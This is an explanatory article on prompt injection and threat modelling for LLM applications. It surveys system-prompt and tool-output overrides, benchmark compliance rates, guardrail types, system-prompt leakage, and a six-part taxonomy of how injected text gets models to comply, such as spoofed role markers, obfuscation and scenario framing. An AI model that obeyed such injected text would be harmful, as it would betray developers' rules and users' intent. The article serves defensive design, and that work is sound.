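# Attack steps for prompt injection: how crafted prompts bypass system-prompt guardrails, and how to record them in a threat model

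## Prompt injection and threat modelling: the basics

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes a passage that reaches the model's input, and the model follows it as though it came from the application's developer or user. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for LLM applications since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct such passages.

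Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, preferably while the design is still easy to change. Threat modellers write down threats and, under some of them, add attack steps, which are short lines recording how the threat could come about. *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes the attack step "Perform crafted prompt injection to bypass system prompt guardrails". To understand this step, a reader needs to know what a system prompt is and how a stranger's text ends up beside it.

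### What goes into the model's input

A shop that wants an assistant on its website will probably call a vendor's model over the internet. Each time a customer writes something, the shop's code builds an input and sends it to the model.

The input opens with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as the assistant's purpose, its tone, subjects to avoid, and perhaps a rule against recommending competitors. Next comes the user message, which is whatever the customer typed. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, compares the developer's instructions to a function definition, which holds the rules, and the user's message to the function's arguments, which supply the material for one run. OpenAI also states that its models give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. Unlike a function's arguments, however, a user message can sometimes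 override the rules.

The input can also include outside content. The model wasn't trained on the shop's stock list or last week's product reviews, so the shop's code searches for relevant passages and pastes them into the input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Emails, web pages, uploaded files and notes saved from earlier conversations get in the same way. Plenty of this content can fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. According to OpenAI, context windows range from a little over 100,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) to a million.

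Damianakis and Psounis write the input as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user message and $d$ is the outside content. The model should follow the instructions in $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as material to work on.

The developer's instructions and the customer's message are separate in the programmer's code, but the model receives them as one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, gives an example in which a system message tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate and a user message asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A template joins the two into a single text, where only a short marker in front of each part distinguishes the developer's words from the customer's. A final marker shows where the reply should begin, and the model continues from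 there.

Outside content may even end up inside the system prompt. OpenAI suggests ordering the developer's message as identity, instructions, examples and then context, which is the added material, and recommends tags to show where a document starts and stops. A shop that added customer reviews this way would be putting strangers' text in its own system prompt.

### What changes when the model can call tools

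An assistant that only writes text can embarrass the shop or mislead a customer. Many applications also give the model tools, which are operations such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, ordinary code, not the model, runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. In the weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends the model the tool's definition, the original prompt, the model's request and the reading of 25 degrees together, and the model then writes its sentence about Paris.

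A tool that opens an email adds the sender's words to the model's input in the middle of a task, after the user has stopped typing. The input also includes the tools' descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. A developer who adds a tool with a description written by someone else therefore puts that person's text in the system prompt.

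Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent (a model that plans and calls tools over several steps) with permission to write to a database. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that designers assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds of any amount, then by this rule anyone who can get text into its input might be able to do the same. This is a pessimistic forecast of a typical attack, but a sensible assumption to design around.

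### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, and the injected text arrives in the user message. The example behind Willison's post came from Riley Goodside, who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions and print a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain such tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but the injection still worked.

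That added warning was a guardrail, a measure intended to keep a model within its permitted behaviour, and Goodside had written it as an instruction in the prompt. His second attempt is thus a small example of what the AWS line describes. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and vendors have since trained their models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, so the example shows the form of the attack but not how likely it is to succeed today.

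Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who puts the text somewhere the application will read it. The security consultant Adam Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, describes a harmless one on his own website: a comment asking any LLM that summarises the page to work in some praise for his training courses. Somebody who asks an assistant for a summary has done nothing unusual and has no particular reason to look for the comment. If the model complies, the summary comes with an advertisement. (Shostack does not report how often that happens.)

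In the notation above, the attacker has some text $x$ and places it either in $u$, which makes the injection direct, or in one of the pieces of $d$, which makes it indirect. Damianakis and Psounis then state the attacker's problem as a search for the text with the best chance of success:

$$\sup_{x} \; \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(C,x)$ is the input with $x$ placed in it, $R$ is the model's response, $O$ is what the attacker wants, and the judge is a fixed test of whether the response achieves $O$ in breach of the application's rules. The formula contains a probability because models generate text partly at random. The same text can fail on one attempt and work on another, so a single failure gives a defender little information.

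The two routes differ most in the user's role. In direct injection, the user is the adversary, and the shop can at least require users to log in, limit how often they write, or ban them. In indirect injection, the user is usually a victim, and the attacker may never have visited the site. David C instead defines prompt injection as something developers do when they join their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt and then treat the response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. Both views are useful in a threat model, because an attack step records what the attacker does, while the joining is the part the developer can redesign.

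### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by what the attacker is trying to defeat, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application through untrusted input joined to a trusted prompt, so an attack that doesn't involve joining the two is not prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters that the vendor built into the model. People often use "prompt injection" for any clever prompt that gets a model to misbehave, a usage Willison complained about.

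A customer who gets the shop's assistant to recommend a competitor has carried out a prompt injection, not a jailbreak, because the rule they broke exists only in the shop's system prompt. The model's training doesn't discourage it from discussing other shops. But if someone asks the bare model for dangerous instructions, with no application around it, the model refuses because of its training. Getting past that refusal by presenting the request as a fond memory of a grandmother, a well-known trick, is a jailbreak and not an injection, because there was no system prompt to override. Damianakis and Psounis use roughly these two cases to argue that neither category contains the other, though they overlap. A customer who got the shop's assistant to produce the dangerous instructions would have done both.

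Other writers distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection differently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass of injection, or one of its goals. Shostack discusses the grandmother trick under prompt injection without asking whether a system prompt was present. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes jailbreaking as gaining access to the model's internal workings and injection as manipulating its output. Its description of jailbreaking seems wrong, since a role-play prompt doesn't give anyone access to a model's internals.

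The narrower definition is more useful for threat modelling because it sorts attacks by whose rule they break. A vendor can train a model to refuse weapons questions for every customer, but it cannot know that a particular shop does not want its rivals mentioned. A good score on jailbreak tests is therefore weak evidence that the model will follow the shop's own rules.

### Threat modelling in four questions

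Shostack defines threat modelling as a collection of techniques for analysing a system's security proactively. Most current methods rest on four questions that he worked out between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) is particular about their wording. The first is "What are we working on?" and the second is "What can go wrong?" The third asks what the team will "do about it", and the fourth, for when the work is finished, is "Did we do a good job?"

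The first question says "working on" to keep the scope to the part now being changed. "What are we building?" would tend to lead the team to review the whole system, so a shop with a ten-year-old website and a new assistant should look at the assistant and its connections. The second question leaves out the word "threat" because technical people will argue about what counts as one. In the third, "do about it" is broader than "fix" because a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. For example, the shop might decide that its assistant does not need a refund tool.

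AWS, like many others, asks the fourth question as "Did we do a good enough job?" This version comes from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which colleagues of Shostack wrote with beginners in mind. Shostack sees the appeal of the wording but thinks it draws attention away from the long term, partly because "good enough" is hard to assess. For prompt injection, the weaker wording may be more realistic. David C expects that developers may never be able to eliminate the risk as they can with SQL injection. If he is right, a team has to decide how much of the risk is tolerable and whether the system should use an LLM at all.

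Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram, a drawing of the parts of a system and the data that moves between them. Shostack accepts other kinds of drawing, and the format matters less than the contents. *How do we model threats?*, a guide from the blockchain network Stellar, lists processes, data flows, data stores, areas of control and the places where one part trusts another. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and a diagram without any is not much help for security. Shostack describes a student of his who judged an LLM-made diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter.

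The obvious trust boundary on the shop's diagram runs between the customer's browser and the shop's server. Product reviews are easier to misplace because they are stored in the shop's own database, but they belong on the untrusted side because strangers wrote them. In an application built on an LLM, the boundary has to depend on who wrote the text, not where it is stored, because the model enforces no boundary between instructions and data once both are in its input. Another boundary belongs between the model and the order system, since any refund request may have originated in a review.

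### From what can go wrong to how

A threat statement answers the second question in one sentence, naming who could do what, under which conditions, with what harm to which asset. An attack step goes one level down. Here is a pair from AWS, with the first sentence in paraphrase:

- **Threat statement:** Someone with access to the public application can inject prompts that overwrite the system prompt and so obtain other patients' health data, harming the confidentiality of the database.
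- **Attack step:** "Perform crafted prompt injection to bypass system prompt guardrails".

AWS describes the threat statement as "what can go wrong" and the attack step as "how it can go wrong". The attack step here does not name an attacker, a patient or a database, and would mean little on its own. When it is listed under the threat statement, a developer can attach a specific control to it and a tester can try it. A threat may have several attack steps or none, as AWS treats them as optional for all but the most serious threats.

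AWS's threat statement partly overlaps with the attack step because it mentions injected prompts, which are how the attack is carried out, as well as what the attacker achieves. A stricter version would say only that an outsider obtains other patients' data through the public application. That would remain true if the attacker used a stolen password, and the injection would appear only in the attack step.

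## Why system-prompt rules can be overridden

After a successful injection, the developer's rules are still in the model's input, word for word, but the model's reply breaks them. The AWS threat statement is therefore inaccurate in describing injected prompts as overwriting the system prompt.

Suppose the shop's system prompt $s$ forbids the assistant to recommend competitors. The model processes $s$, the customer's message $u$ and any outside data $d$, such as a product review, as one sequence. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete. The rule can affect the reply only by making some tokens less likely, and the customer's message and the outside data affect the reply through the same calculation. Unless the shop builds one, no program checks the finished reply against the rule and blocks it if it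 breaks the rule.

The priority of $s$ is a tendency that the vendor has trained into the model. It is often strong by now, but the right wording can still override it. Ordinary software enforces permissions with a check that $s$ doesn't have. When a warehouse clerk tries to open the payroll file, the operating system looks up the clerk's account and refuses, however the clerk phrases the request.

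This is why Damianakis and Psounis state the attacker's problem as a search over wordings. Write $p(x)$ for the probability in their formula that injected text $x$ succeeds. Besides responses that break the rules in $s$, the judge counts those that achieve the attacker's objective against the user's original intent, as when a review hijacks a customer's request for a summary. The attacker seeks the supremum of $p(x)$, in effect the success rate of the best text, over the set $V^k$ of all texts of $k$ tokens from the model's vocabulary $V$. With 100,000 tokens to choose from and a text of 50 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$ candidates, so neither side can try them all. Most would achieve nothing. Even among the distinct texts that people submitted to two public attack competitions, Damianakis and Psounis count only about 2% that worked. But a defender who tests $n$ texts measures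 an average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)$$

and this can be close to zero while the supremum is close to one.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Database developers had a similar problem and largely solved it. A web developer who pastes a customer's surname into the text of a query lets the customer write part of the query. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the query with a placeholder and sends the surname separately. The database determines what the query does before it uses the surname, so it treats whatever the customer typed only as a surname to look for. This works for every possible input, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's wording.

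Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that LLMs have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which separates instructions from data in a database. An LLM has only one operation, predicting the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses an LLM tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model processes the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line in the same way, as text from which to predict its verdict. Developers can try to detect injections, mark the data as data, or train the model to prioritise instructions, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that LLMs don't make.

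David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with an LLM they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and limit the damage.

This argument doesn't establish how often a model will mistake data for instructions. A model that only predicts tokens could still learn to predict quite dependably that a reply will not act on commands found in an email. Researchers have also tried to build the separation in. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate channels and relies on a model specially trained to follow only the instruction channel. This looks more like a parameterised query,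 but the model still has to learn to ignore commands in the data, and a shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't retrain it. So David C seems right that current models can't give the assurance a database gives, though how far short they fall is an empirical question.

### The ranking that vendors train models to follow

Vendors have mainly responded by teaching models whose text should count for more. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents in a ranking like this:

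| Authority | Text or rules |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model trainer's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The system prompt of the platform or provider |
| High | The developer's prompt and most tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's message and settings |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's own earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents, automatically saved memories, text quoted inside a user message |

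By default, lower-tier text must not override a higher-tier instruction, however authoritative the text sounds. The ranking is not a standard, and it has exceptions. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting tools to models, specifies that tool descriptions are untrusted by default, so they have no authority even though other tool definitions rank high.

The ranking of instructions depends on who wrote them, but the model's input indicates the source only by the text's position and the markers around it. If customer reviews end up in the shop's system prompt, a model that applied the ranking perfectly to its input would follow any instructions in those reviews.

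In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank system messages over user messages and user messages over tool outputs. Later researchers have taught the ranking by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and the rewarded ones become more likely. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one such procedure with two levels, the system prompt and the user prompt. Each training example pairs the two, and another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rewrites half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained should follow the instructions as usual unless they conflict, in which case it should keep to the system prompt, reject the conflicting part of the request and still help with the rest. The examples without conflict presumably stop the model from learning to refuse whenever it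 sees a system prompt.

Training makes the model more likely to follow $s$ on inputs like the training examples. No step in this procedure adds a check that replies follow $s$, so the developer has to hope that the behavior extends to inputs unlike those examples.

The grading can also go wrong. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that models acting as judges tend to prefer a reply that follows the user and violates the system prompt. On examples from an older benchmark with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. If a judge like that supplied the rewards, training could teach a model to rank user instructions above the system prompt. A team that used such a judge to grade its own injection tests would also get unreliable results.

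### How reliably models keep the rules

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, put 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In 499 of the conflicts the user asks for something the system prompt rules out, such as a forbidden word. In the other 1,824 the user's request is harmless and the conflicting instruction sits in something a tool returns, for example an email or a product description. A program marked each reply as a pass or a fail, with help from a judge model where the criterion was a matter of meaning. (The researchers compared the judge with human labels on 300 replies and found no disagreement.)

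| Model | System prompt kept against the user (%) | User's task kept against tool output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The models averaged above 96% on control tasks without a conflict, so most of the failures probably come from the conflict and not from an inability to do the task. A model can be good at following its system prompt when users contradict it and much worse at ignoring instructions in a tool's output, as Grok 4.20 was. Open-weight models did worse than closed ones in both columns, and the gap was larger for tool output (55.5% against 79.3% on average).

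How often a rule holds also depends on what it restricts. Rules about permitted topics and attitudes, such as a ban on discussing competitors, held in 93.8% of cases on average. A ban on one named tool held in 89.5%, and a ban on calling any tool held in only 53.2%. A shop that gives its assistant a refund tool and relies on a written rule never to use it risks a failure rate of around one in ten, which might be tolerable for awkward remarks about a competitor but hardly for refunds.

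Better wording can reduce overrides but doesn't eliminate them. McCauley and colleagues compared plainly stated rules with versions that also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. Average compliance when users tried to override the rules rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the system prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, the score dropped to 85.0%, but a pass then required both keeping the rule and giving that refusal, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the rule more often. For injections in tool output, adding a detailed warning to the system prompt raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

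These tests do not show why a model follows one source over another. A system prompt comes first, has its own role marker and usually reads like a policy, and the model could be responding to any of these. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied them separately on 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. In one trial, the operator, the repository configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different capitalization style for the same field names. A reply could satisfy only one of them, so a program could identify which source the model followed without a judge. The researchers scored almost 1.9 million replies this way.

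In all the Qwen models, a rule placed first in the system message usually lost to later lines that conflicted with it. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B followed the rule in about 6% of the replies that obeyed either side. The two gpt-oss models, whose training explicitly ranked system over developer over user, mostly followed the developer's line when they acted at all. In tasks about calling tools and writing files, the same rule won more often when the researchers sent it first as a user message with a label naming the operator than when they put it in the real system message. The difference was between 6 and 49 percentage points in every model, with thinking on or off.

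Laddha and colleagues also tried giving each instruction an explicit priority number and telling the model that the lower number wins. Qwen3.5-9B followed this ranking in 91% of cases with its thinking mode on and 73% with it off. But for every model, the data rule out a 95% compliance rate among usable replies, even with only two priority levels. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the replies to two-way conflicts flagged the disagreement or hedged, so a developer reading the logs can't count on the model to mention that a rule was overridden.

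These results are much worse than an average of 84.6%, probably because many of the models are small and because nothing marks one of the conflicting lines as a prohibition and the other as an attempt to get round it. The figures from McCauley and colleagues for Qwen 3 235B fit this explanation. When user messages conflicted with the rules, the model followed plainly stated rules 33.1% of the time and reinforced versions 70.6% of the time.

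*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also finds large differences between models when system and user instructions conflict over formatting, vocabulary or style. Some of its eight models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from the model's internal activity which instruction it would follow. By steering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. This experiment covers only one model and four conflicts, so it is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the system prompt being one of several influences on the model's output, which the others can outweigh.

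### What better training has improved

The most direct comparison available is between GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.4 on the same benchmark. Failures against users fell from 9.2% to 1.7%, and failures against tool output fell from 10.7% to 2.8%. The improvement is large, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy training from OpenAI's other changes. Both models have since had successors. An application built on a strong recent model will resist most casual attempts, including the kind that worked on GPT-3 in 2022.

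Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100.0% on tool output over roughly 9,000 runs, but that score is an average over texts that the researchers fixed in advance. An attacker who can watch the replies and revise the text is looking for the most effective text possible, and the benchmark does not estimate how often that text would succeed.

Records of real incidents are harder to interpret. OWASP (2026) published the newest edition of its list in August, and its ranking took incident records into account for the first time, 7,714 in all. Prompt injection came first because practitioners voted it first, and their vote carries three-quarters of the weight. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident records alone. The OWASP team attributes this to a "defense effect", in which organisations work hard on prompt injection, so fewer successful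 attacks reach public databases. That may be part of the explanation, but successful injections may also go unreported because they often look like odd replies.

### Five things called guardrails

The AWS attack step specifies "system prompt guardrails". The qualifier "system prompt" matters because people use "guardrail" for at least five different measures, and the effect of a successful injection on each measure depends on whether the model itself enforces it.

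| Guardrail | What does the guarding | Can the model's compliance defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rule | The model, following a written instruction | Yes |
| Trained refusal | The model, following its safety training | Yes |
| Input classifier | A separate program that inspects text before the model reads it | No, but the attacker's wording may get past it |
| Output filter | A separate program that inspects the reply | Partly, since a compliant model may disguise the reply |
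| Permission enforced in code | Ordinary code that checks each request from the model | No, but the model can misuse whatever the code allows |

Suppose a shop doesn't want its assistant to issue refunds above £50. A rule in the system prompt works only as long as the model follows it. Trained refusal doesn't help, because vendors don't train models to enforce one shop's refund limit. An output filter that reads only the assistant's messages to customers would miss a refund request sent directly to the order system. If the order system itself rejects refunds above £50, the limit holds regardless of the model's input. An attacker could still obtain a series of £49 refunds, so the code should also check that the customer bought something and has not already been refunded for it.

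Alam and colleagues built an input filter that applies the authority ranking outside the model. Their gateway keeps system, developer, user and retrieved text separate, and searches the user and retrieved text for suspicious phrases, imitations of a system message and patterns that a rule forbids. It then passes the request on, removes the imitation or blocks the request. In a test, it stopped all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a typical delay of 0.04 milliseconds. But the researchers wrote the test themselves, and the sample attack they print contains nearly the same phrase as one of their blocking rules. They acknowledge that the test set is small and not very varied. David C warns against this type of filter because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Some input classifiers are language models, which recognise more paraphrases but may also be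 open to injection.

### System-prompt leakage

Developers can't rely on secrecy to stop attackers getting round system-prompt rules. An application may reveal its hidden instructions, a failure called system-prompt leakage, and an attacker may not even need the exact text. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that someone who keeps using an application and watching its replies will almost certainly work out many of its rules. It therefore advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

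The 2026 edition renames the category Hidden Context Exposure and widens it to everything the application gives the model without showing the user, such as tool definitions and retrieved policy documents. The edition's central advice, quoted by Invicti, is to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of an attacker who extracts only the names and parameters of an assistant's tools. The attacker then knows which operations to target in the next injection, even though no password has leaked and no rule has been broken.

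How much a leak matters depends on what the system prompt contains. It should not contain a database password, for example, because anyone who reads the prompt then has the password. In OWASP's 2025 example, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot states that a customer may move at most $5,000 a day. If the payment system enforces that limit, an attacker who reads the prompt learns only a figure that the bank could have published. If only the prompt enforces it, the bank is exposed even without a leak, because a customer could talk the model past the limit without knowing the figure. OWASP therefore recommends handling authorisation and privilege separation outside the model, in deterministic, auditable code. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, it recommends using several agents, each with only the permissions its own task requires.

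## Six ways injected text gets a model to comply

The shop can enforce a refund limit in code, but it will probably rely on the model to follow softer rules, such as the ban on recommending competitors. A threat model can list the mechanisms by which injected text gets a model to break such a rule, but not every wording, because an attacker can vary the wording endlessly. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish six mechanisms in PIAtlas, the taxonomy at the centre of their October 2026 survey.

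Most earlier taxonomies sort attacks at least partly by the attacker's goal, by the route to the model or by how the attacker found the wording. PIAtlas sets these aside and sorts only by how the attacker built the text. Suppose someone wants a product review to make the shop's assistant recommend a rival. The request and the route are then fixed, but the attacker can still change other parts of the review to make compliance more likely. Damianakis and Psounis describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text:

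| Decision | Part of the injected text | Mechanism that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an instruction, and how does it rank against the others? | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation |
| Who wrote it? | The apparent source | Structural spoofing |
| What does it mean? | Its legibility | Obfuscation |
| Is there a good reason to comply? | The reason given | Social engineering |
| In what situation does the request arise? | The supposed world or role | Scenario framing |
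| What form should the reply take? | The demands on the reply | Output coercion |

This is a simplified account of how models behave, and the six decisions need not correspond to separate steps inside the model.

### Instruction manipulation

The simplest injection is a bare command that gives no reason and doesn't pretend to come from anyone in particular. It can work because vendors train models to follow instructions, and models don't reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read.

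An attacker can strengthen the command by telling the model to ignore earlier rules, as Goodside's text did with GPT-3, or by stressing the command's importance. Less conspicuously, the attacker can present the request as another step in the user's task, phrase it as a statement of how things are done, or attach a condition so that it takes effect later. The attacker can also ask for something that looks harmless but amounts to the same thing, such as a hint about a secret instead of the secret itself.

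An analyst can recognise instruction manipulation by comparing the instruction in the text with the task the model already had. Nearly every injection passes this test, because every injection contains some instruction. Damianakis and Psounis therefore apply it last, and they classify a text as instruction manipulation alone when it passes none of the other five tests.

### Structural spoofing

In structural spoofing, an attacker puts fake role markers, or other imitations of the application's format, into text that comes from outside the application. The attacker might imitate a system message, invent an earlier exchange in which the assistant agreed to something, or make a product review look like the result of a tool call. Models learn in training to rely on a fixed conversation format, so they can give text that imitates it more authority than its author has.

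Damianakis and Psounis cite work by Chang, Jun and Lee in which forged role markers inside tool output could override the ranking of instructions that vendors train models to follow. Laddha and colleagues similarly found that a labelled user message can carry more weight than a real system message.

Structural spoofing is identified by the text's form rather than its content. A reviewer who claims in an ordinary sentence to be the shop's manager is using social engineering, while one who makes the same claim by imitating a system message's label is using structural spoofing. The distinction matters to a developer because the shop's code can find and remove counterfeit labels, but an ordinary sentence about a manager could be innocent.

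### Obfuscation

Obfuscation changes an instruction's form but keeps its meaning. An attacker might encode the words, alter individual characters, switch languages, split the instruction into pieces, bury it in irrelevant material or rewrite it as code. Damianakis and Psounis also include seemingly meaningless strings that a computer search has found to influence a model.

Obfuscation works because detectors often handle only plain English and the examples vendors use to train models against attacks include few disguised ones, while a capable model can still interpret many of the disguises. This mechanism fits the scheme of six decisions less neatly than the others. Damianakis and Psounis require every technique to act on the model, not just on a detector, yet part of the advantage they describe comes from detectors that can interpret less than the model can. In a threat model, obfuscation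 is probably best treated as a way to help another mechanism succeed.

An analyst recognises obfuscation by restoring the text to plain form and comparing it with the original. This has to come before the other tests, which need a readable instruction. White text on a white page is hidden from people, but it is a feature of delivery rather than obfuscation because the model receives ordinary words. Invisible characters count as obfuscation if they reach the model as part of its input.

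### Social engineering

Here the attacker gives the model a reason to comply, in prose, by making a claim about the speaker or the real world. The speaker might claim to be an administrator, face an emergency, have the customer's consent or be doing authorised research. This method also includes flattery, incentives, moral arguments and getting the model to agree to a small request before making a larger one.

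Models learn from human writing, in which people often give in to this sort of pressure, and vendors then train the models to be helpful. The shop wants some of that behaviour, because a customer whose parcel hasn't arrived in time for a funeral should get a sympathetic answer. But the assistant usually can't check whether the funeral is real.

To tell social engineering from instruction manipulation, it helps to ask whether the claim, if true, would seem to justify an exception. A claim that a customer will miss a flight in an hour would, so it is social engineering. Calling an instruction important only adds emphasis, so it belongs under instruction manipulation.

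### Scenario framing

Scenario framing exploits a model's ability to play roles. Vendors train a model to behave as an assistant, and both its caution and its choice of which instructions to follow depend partly on that role. Because the model is also good at playing other roles, an attacker can weaken both by injecting text that casts it as a different character, or that presents the exchange as a story, a simulation, a game or a special mode with other rules.

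Scenario framing can look a lot like social engineering. Social engineering supplies a reason within the real situation, while scenario framing replaces the situation. A customer who claims to be a security tester is using social engineering, because the claim is about a person. If the customer instead tells the assistant that it is running in a test environment where refunds aren't real, that is scenario framing, because it changes the supposed situation. Similarly, giving a real-world purpose for a request is social engineering, and setting the request in a fictional world is scenario framing.

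### Output coercion

Output coercion dictates how the reply must begin, forbids refusals or questions, or imposes a format with no room for them. It exploits the fact that a reply that begins as though the model had agreed tends to continue that way, because a refusal partway through would be an unlikely continuation. It also relies on the model's training to produce exact formats on request, which developers need when another program will read the output.

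Injected text counts as output coercion if it imposes a hard constraint on the reply. A request for a careful or detailed answer doesn't count, but forbidding the model to refuse or dictating its next words does. Arguing that the model has no reason to refuse is social engineering, and faking its previous words is structural spoofing.

### Wording each mechanism as an attack step

The AWS attack step covers all six mechanisms at once. These are narrower versions:

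| Mechanism | Attack step |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Insert an instruction that cancels, outranks or adds to the assistant's task |
| Structural spoofing | Format untrusted text as a system message, earlier turn or tool result so that the model gives it too much authority |
| Obfuscation | Disguise an instruction so that input checks miss it but the model can still interpret it |
| Social engineering | Invent an identity, emergency or purpose that seems to justify an exception to the rules |
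| Scenario framing | Place the model in a role, fiction or supposed test in which the rules appear not to apply |
| Output coercion | Constrain the reply so that it leaves no room for a refusal, warning or question |

Each line starts with the attacker's action and ends with its intended effect on the model or its checks. A team can add how the text reaches the model when that matters, for example "through a product review".

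One attack may need several lines. Suppose a review opens with a fake system label, claims that the writer is a manager in a hurry, requests a refund and forbids the assistant to ask for confirmation. The fake label is structural spoofing, the claim to be a manager in a hurry is social engineering, the refund request is instruction manipulation and the ban on asking for confirmation is output coercion. Damianakis and Psounis label the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts, and an attack gets all the labels given to its pieces.

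The tests classify text that someone already considers an injection. They are much less useful for detecting injections, because legitimate customers are also in a hurry, ask for replies in a table and occasionally request a story.

### How well supported the six are

Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text could affect whether a model complies, rather than starting from a collection of attacks and grouping them. They drew on how vendors train and prompt models, how models imitate human writing, and which attacks researchers had already documented. Each part of the text that an attacker could vary independently became a class. They list 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms under the six classes, and expect both lists to grow.

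They then compared the scheme with existing data. They assembled 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled 8,663 templates, which are attacks with the particular request removed where possible. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 were sampled from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust their texts to its defences. An LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, read each template, chose every technique that applied from the fixed list and quoted the words that justified each choice.

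To check the model's labels, the first author labelled 300 of the templates without seeing its answers. The author and the model agreed on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes and on the full set of classes for 87.3% of the templates. For the narrower techniques, they chose identical sets only 56% of the time, so results about classes deserve more trust than results about techniques. No second person labelled the templates, so it is unclear how consistently other people would apply the rules.

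The 8,663 labels can't show that six classes are enough, because the model could only choose from the list. Earlier taxonomies provide better evidence. Damianakis and Psounis took 1,488 categories from 44 of them and placed 779 in at least one of the six classes. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the route, and none required a seventh class. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very severe. The designers of the classes also placed the categories, and because any injection that meets no other class's test counts as instruction manipulation, a new mechanism could end up there unnoticed.

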